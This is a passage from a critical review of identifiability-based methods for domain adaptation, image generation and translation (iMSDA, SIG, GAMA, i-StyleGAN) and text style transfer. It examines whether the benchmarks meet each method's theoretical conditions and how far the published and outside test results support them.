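Each benchmark has only four domains, while the theorem requires nine for the four style variables that iMSDA uses. Four domains would be enough for one style variable, but Kong and colleagues tested iMSDA only with two, four and eight style variables.

iMSDA may still have recovered the style, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. With four domains, the proof has three equations for eight unknowns at each point, so the equations alone can't force the unknowns to be zero. But a false model would have to satisfy the equations at every point and also match the full distribution in each domain, which might still be impossible. The theorem gives no guarantee either way, so the benchmark results can't demonstrate it.

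The SIG experiment on PACS doesn't meet the method's theoretical condition. Li and colleagues use 86 latent variables that depend on the domain, the label or both, so the condition requires 87 combinations of domain and label. PACS has four domains and seven labels, which give only 28 combinations.

Kong and colleagues also used PACS to test how the number of style variables affects accuracy:

| Style variables | PACS average | Sketch only |
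|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.66 ± 0.98 | 86.25 ± 3.05 |
| 4 | 93.48 ± 0.34 | 89.22 ± 0.73 |
| 8 | 92.05 ± 2.14 | 86.15 ± 5.2 |

They argue that two variables are too few to capture the differences between domains, while eight violate minimal change. The averages are consistent with this, but the differences between them are small compared with the spread. Nearly all of the gap between two and four variables comes from sketches, and on art paintings two variables did slightly better than four. The clearest pattern is that results were most stable with four.

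It is also unclear how anyone would have picked four, or the weight of the autoencoder loss, without seeing the target labels. Kong and colleagues fixed α₁ at 0.1 and chose α₂ from four values, a different one for each benchmark, but they don't explain how they chose. If they compared accuracy on the target domain, they used information a real user wouldn't have, and the reported figures are somewhat too high. Picking the best of four settings could easily produce a gain of 0.4 points, which is all the autoencoder loss adds on Office-Home.

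The problem is bigger for GAMA, the method Ng and colleagues built on their more general theory. GAMA has five loss weights, with separate values for each target domain. On PACS, for example, one weight is 0.0007 when the target is photos and 0.009 when it is sketches.

### DomainNet and later results

DomainNet is a much harder benchmark, with 0.6 million pictures, 345 categories and six domains. Li and colleagues report an average of 47.5% for iMSDA, which had led on the two smaller benchmarks. SIG (53.0%), the 2021 method DRT+ST (51.3%), SPS (49.2%) and PFDA (48.5%) all scored higher.

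Li and colleagues presumably got the 47.5% by running iMSDA themselves, since Kong and colleagues didn't test on DomainNet. That would not be an independent test, because Zhang and Guangyi Chen co-wrote both papers.

It is tempting to credit SIG's lead of 5.5 points to its weaker assumptions, but SIG also has several components that iMSDA lacks:

- For each class, an alignment loss pulls the average latent values of the source pictures towards those of the target pictures that the model assigns to that class.
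- Another loss discourages predictions that hesitate between two classes, much like iMSDA's entropy loss.
- SIG also includes MDD, an existing method for aligning domains.
- On DomainNet, extra attention modules in the ResNet use the identity of the domain to decide which features matter most.

Li and colleagues don't say whether iMSDA had the same attention modules. In their ablation on Office-Home, both the class alignment and the autoencoder loss helped. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the theory from that of the other additions on DomainNet, where the gap is largest.

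SIG's alignment loss is meant to handle label shift, but the standard benchmarks don't vary label frequencies in a controlled way. *Latent Covariate Shift* (2022) provides a better test by resampling PACS into three versions in which the label frequencies of any two domains differ by a set amount. These data violate iMSDA's assumption that label frequencies stay the same.

By 2025, progress on the two smaller benchmarks, PACS and Office-Home, had slowed. Ng and colleagues report 93.7% and 77.3% for GAMA, against 93.5% and 76.2% for iMSDA, which is still the strongest competitor in their table, ahead of several methods from 2023. But they leave out SIG, whose published averages of 93.9% and 77.8% are both higher than GAMA's.

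None of this replicates iMSDA, because SIG and GAMA both copy its PACS and Office-Home figures from the original paper. GAMA's ablation also resembles iMSDA's. Removing all of GAMA's autoencoder losses lowers accuracy on Office-Home only from 77.3% to 75.9%.

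## Image generation and translation

### Which cat goes with which dog

A model that learned what a particular cat would look like as a dog could generate matching pictures, such as a cat and a dog in the same pose. It could also translate an existing photograph of a cat into one of a dog. Both tasks require the joint distribution of cat and dog images, but separate, unpaired collections of cat and dog photographs give only the distribution for each species.

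Suppose half of the cats face left and half face right, and the same is true of the dogs. Here are three ways to match 100 cats with 100 dogs:

| Pairing | Both left | Cat left, dog right | Cat right, dog left | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pose | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Opposite pose | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Random | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Every row contains 50 left-facing cats and 50 left-facing dogs, so more unpaired photographs can't help distinguish between the rows. The number of pairs in which both animals face left could be anything from 0 to 50. Unequal shares of left-facing and right-facing animals narrow this range but don't determine the number. If 70% of each species faced left, it could still be anything from 40 to 70.

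CycleGAN trains one network to turn cats into dogs and another to turn them back, and penalises any difference between the original picture and the round-trip result. The opposite-pose pairing incurs no penalty, because reversing the pose twice restores it. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2024) identifies such swaps as the likely main reason translated pictures often have the wrong content.

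*Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* uses minimal change to choose among the pairings. Shrestha and Fu restate its theorem and that of Kong and colleagues as a single result, in which assumptions A1 to A4 imply that the style is component-wise identifiable and the content is block-wise identifiable.

The two papers use this result differently. Domain adaptation needs a further argument to get from the latent variables to the target domain's labels, whereas image generation has no labels, and a matching cat and dog are two pictures with the same content. The content variables may be mixed with one another, but this doesn't matter for image generation, because two pictures that agree on the whole learned content block also agree on the whole true one.

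The theorem's weaknesses also apply to translation. Under the rotation that breaks A4, a cat and a dog with the same learned content but different styles would have different true content, so the pairing would be wrong. The theorem also requires three domains for even one style variable, so a model of men's and women's faces can't meet the condition. Cats, dogs and wild animals are enough for one style variable, but one number can hardly describe all the differences between a Siamese cat and a poodle.

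### How i-StyleGAN works

The method is called i-StyleGAN, though Shrestha and Fu call it I-GAN. It builds on StyleGAN2-ADA, an image-generating GAN whose data augmentation helps it learn from small datasets.

The model starts from random noise. One part of the noise becomes the content in the same way for every domain. The other part becomes the style by passing through a domain-specific flow that acts on each variable separately. A single generator, shared by all domains, turns content and style into a picture, and training pushes each domain's pictures to match the real ones. Running the same noise through the cat flow and the dog flow should give a matching pair of pictures.

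This would achieve little if the domain could change every latent variable, because the cat and the dog might then have nothing in common. i-StyleGAN therefore learns a mask that determines which dimensions depend on the domain, and a sparsity penalty keeps their number small. The published code, *i-stylegan*, sets the penalty's weight to 0.1 in its animal-face example.

With the mask, the user doesn't have to choose how many content and style variables to use. Shrestha and Fu object that the user still has to know the total number of variables, which is unlikely in practice, and that the mask has no theoretical support.

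Translation takes another step, because the generator starts from noise and can't take a photograph as input. i-StyleGAN's solution is to train a separate translator, based on an existing system called StarGAN, with an additional loss:

L = L_StarGAN + λ · E‖t(x_cat, s_dog) − x_dog‖

Here x_cat and x_dog are a matching pair from the generator, s_dog is the style that an encoder extracts from x_dog, and t is the translator. The loss is small if the translator turns x_cat into x_dog. The code sets λ to 0.1, while StarGAN's own losses have weights of 1 or 2. The identifiability theorem applies only to the generator, so the translator benefits from it only to the extent that the generated pairs are correct and this loss affects the translator's training.

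The 2023 paper applies the method to five generation tasks and six translation tasks. It reports better performance than other methods and presents this as support for the theory. Whether it is depends on what the performance metrics measure.

### The outside tests

Shrestha and Fu compared i-StyleGAN with their own generator on three datasets. AFHQ has about 15,800 animal faces in three domains (cats, dogs and wild animals). CelebA-HQ has celebrity faces in two domains (men and women). For the third, they divided the larger CelebA collection into seven domains by hair colour, sex and age. They trained every model for 300,000 steps and left the competing methods at their default settings.

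They used two measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, as measured by an image-recognition network. A lower FID is better. Style diversity is the average perceptual difference between pictures with the same content but different randomly drawn styles. A higher value means that the style has more effect.

| Dataset | FID, i-StyleGAN | FID, Shrestha and Fu | Diversity, i-StyleGAN | Diversity, Shrestha and Fu |
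|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ | 6.28 | 6.19 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| CelebA-HQ | 5.91 | 5.70 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.36 ± 0.04 |
| CelebA, 7 domains | 5.18 | 5.27 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.06 |

i-StyleGAN's images are about as realistic as those of plain StyleGAN2-ADA, which had an FID of 8.17 on AFHQ and 5.89 on CelebA-HQ, so splitting the latent variables did not reduce image quality. i-StyleGAN kept the pose the same across species when the content was the same, which is the pairing it was supposed to find. But for a given pose, it produced nearly the same cat whatever style it sampled.

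A model that could produce only one kind of cat would not have such a low FID. The variety probably comes from the content. In a later test, Timilsina and colleagues held i-StyleGAN's style fixed and changed only the content, and the animal's breed changed along with its pose.

The sparsity penalty may encourage this, because it favours models in which the domain changes few dimensions. A single dimension is enough if it does little more than indicate the species, and everything else, including breed, can then go into the content. Such a model could even bring back the pairing problem, since a flexible generator could use the same content code for a left-facing cat and a right-facing dog. That didn't happen with the poses in these tests, perhaps because one network can more easily learn a single way of drawing poses for all species.

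### Why realistic pictures are not enough

FID depends only on the distribution of images in each domain. The three pairings in the table of cats and dogs have the same distribution for each species, so they would all get the same FID. A good score shows that the model at least roughly matches the data, as the theorem requires, but it can't show that the latent variables are right, which is the conclusion the theorem is supposed to add.

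Shrestha and Fu demonstrated this by deliberately giving their own generator the wrong number of latent variables. Their normal setting has 384 content variables and 128 style variables.

| Content variables | Style variables | FID on AFHQ | Effect of changing the style of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 128 | 6.19 | Changes the type of cat |
| 8 | 504 | 6.01 | Changes both the pose and the appearance |
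| 504 | 8 | 6.08 | Changes very little |

The two models that failed to separate content from style had slightly *better* FIDs than the one that succeeded.

Style diversity is more informative, but it can mislead in the other direction. If pose leaks into the style, changing the style also changes the pose, so the pictures differ more and the score rises, just as it would with a greater variety of breeds. To show that the separation works, one would have to check both that the pose stays fixed when the style changes and that the breed stays fixed when the content changes.

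To test directly how well methods separate content from style, Timilsina and colleagues coloured handwritten digits in one domain and their backgrounds in another, so they knew the true content (the digit) and the true style (the colour). They then measured how well a linear regression could predict each from the learned variables. For Shrestha and Fu's generator, R² was 0.77 for content and 0.73 for style. For CSDI-GAN, the new method from Timilsina and colleagues, it was 0.77 for content and 0.90 for style. They didn't include i-StyleGAN, so the comparison doesn't show how well it separates content from style.

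### How robust the comparison is

Shrestha and Fu were proposing a rival method, and people usually put more effort into getting good results from their own model. The gap in diversity also shrank a lot when Timilsina and colleagues, who include Shrestha and Fu, repeated the comparison in 2026 and trained the content-style models from scratch on the same base network. Shrestha and Fu's generator then scored slightly higher than i-StyleGAN on the animals in AFHQ (0.40 to 0.34) and slightly lower on the faces in CelebA-HQ (0.26 to 0.28).

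It isn't clear why the scores changed so much. i-StyleGAN's diversity score on CelebA-HQ quadrupled, while that of Shrestha and Fu's generator fell by more than a quarter. The 2024 result therefore can't establish that i-StyleGAN inevitably loses the style. But the 2026 paper shows other failures. In one set of translations from cats to dogs, i-StyleGAN tended to give the dogs cat-shaped ears and sometimes failed to preserve the pose. These are selected examples, again from a group with a competing method, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

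Both papers also tested translation:

| Test | Method | AFHQ: FID | AFHQ: diversity | CelebA-HQ: FID | CelebA-HQ: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | StarGAN v2 | 16.8 | 0.45 | 13.7 | 0.45 |
| 2024 | i-StyleGAN with translator | 19.6 | 0.46 | 15.3 | 0.29 |
| 2024 | Shrestha and Fu | 13.7 | 0.53 | 16.6 | 0.41 |
| 2026 | StarGAN v2 | 15.0 | 0.36 | 14.3 | 0.31 |
| 2026 | i-StyleGAN | 17.6 | 0.37 | 19.7 | 0.20 |
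| 2026 | Shrestha and Fu | 10.5 | 0.41 | 24.6 | 0.28 |
| 2026 | CSDI-GAN | 7.1 | 0.44 | 12.9 | 0.31 |

The translator's diversity probably comes from StarGAN v2 rather than from a better separation of content and style. In the 2024 test on animals, the translator scored 0.46 for diversity, against 0.16 for i-StyleGAN's generator. But StarGAN v2 scored 0.45 without i-StyleGAN, and its training already includes a term that rewards diverse styles.

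StarGAN v2 also had the better FID in all four comparisons with i-StyleGAN, so these tests provide no evidence that the generated pairs improved translation quality. This is hard to reconcile with the superior performance reported in the 2023 paper, although that paper covers more tasks, and FID doesn't measure whether a translation keeps the right content.

Shrestha and Fu translate a photograph without training a translator. They search for the content and style that make the generator reproduce the photograph as closely as possible, then replace that style with one from the target domain. When they did the same with i-StyleGAN's generator, some of the results looked unrealistic and the styles were less varied. Because the search uses the learned variables directly, its failures are better evidence about the generator than those of a separately trained translator would be.

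### Text and individual concepts

Text, like images, has content and style. A positive review might call a meal "tasty" and a film "thrilling", so the words that express a sentiment depend on the subject, and this dependence varies between domains. i-StyleGAN's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that all latent variables are independent within each domain.

In *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, Yan, Kong and colleagues (2023, with Zhang as last author) allow content and style to depend on each other in ways that differ between domains. Instead of independence, they assume that style affects fewer parts of the text than content does. For example, changing the tense of a sentence usually alters only the verbs, while changing its subject alters many more words. A false style variable that also carried some of the subject would affect too many words,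 so the method can reject it. The assumption also removes the need for many domains.

Yan and colleagues report the best results to date on four large datasets for style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. They used no paired texts or style labels. As with images, good rewriting is only indirect evidence that the method found the true latent variables.

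The assumption seems less natural for photographs than for tense, because changing an animal's breed can affect nearly every pixel of its face. Timilsina and colleagues raise a similar objection for single-cell data, where the hidden variables may influence most of the measurements.

Zhang's group has since turned to smaller units than content and style. In *Learning Vision and Language Concepts for Controllable Image Generation*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) look for "atomic concepts" in pictures and text that can be used to generate or edit images. This goal is more demanding than i-StyleGAN's, because a model has to separate the concepts from one another to change one feature of a picture and leave the rest alone. Recovering the content only as a block would no longer be enough.
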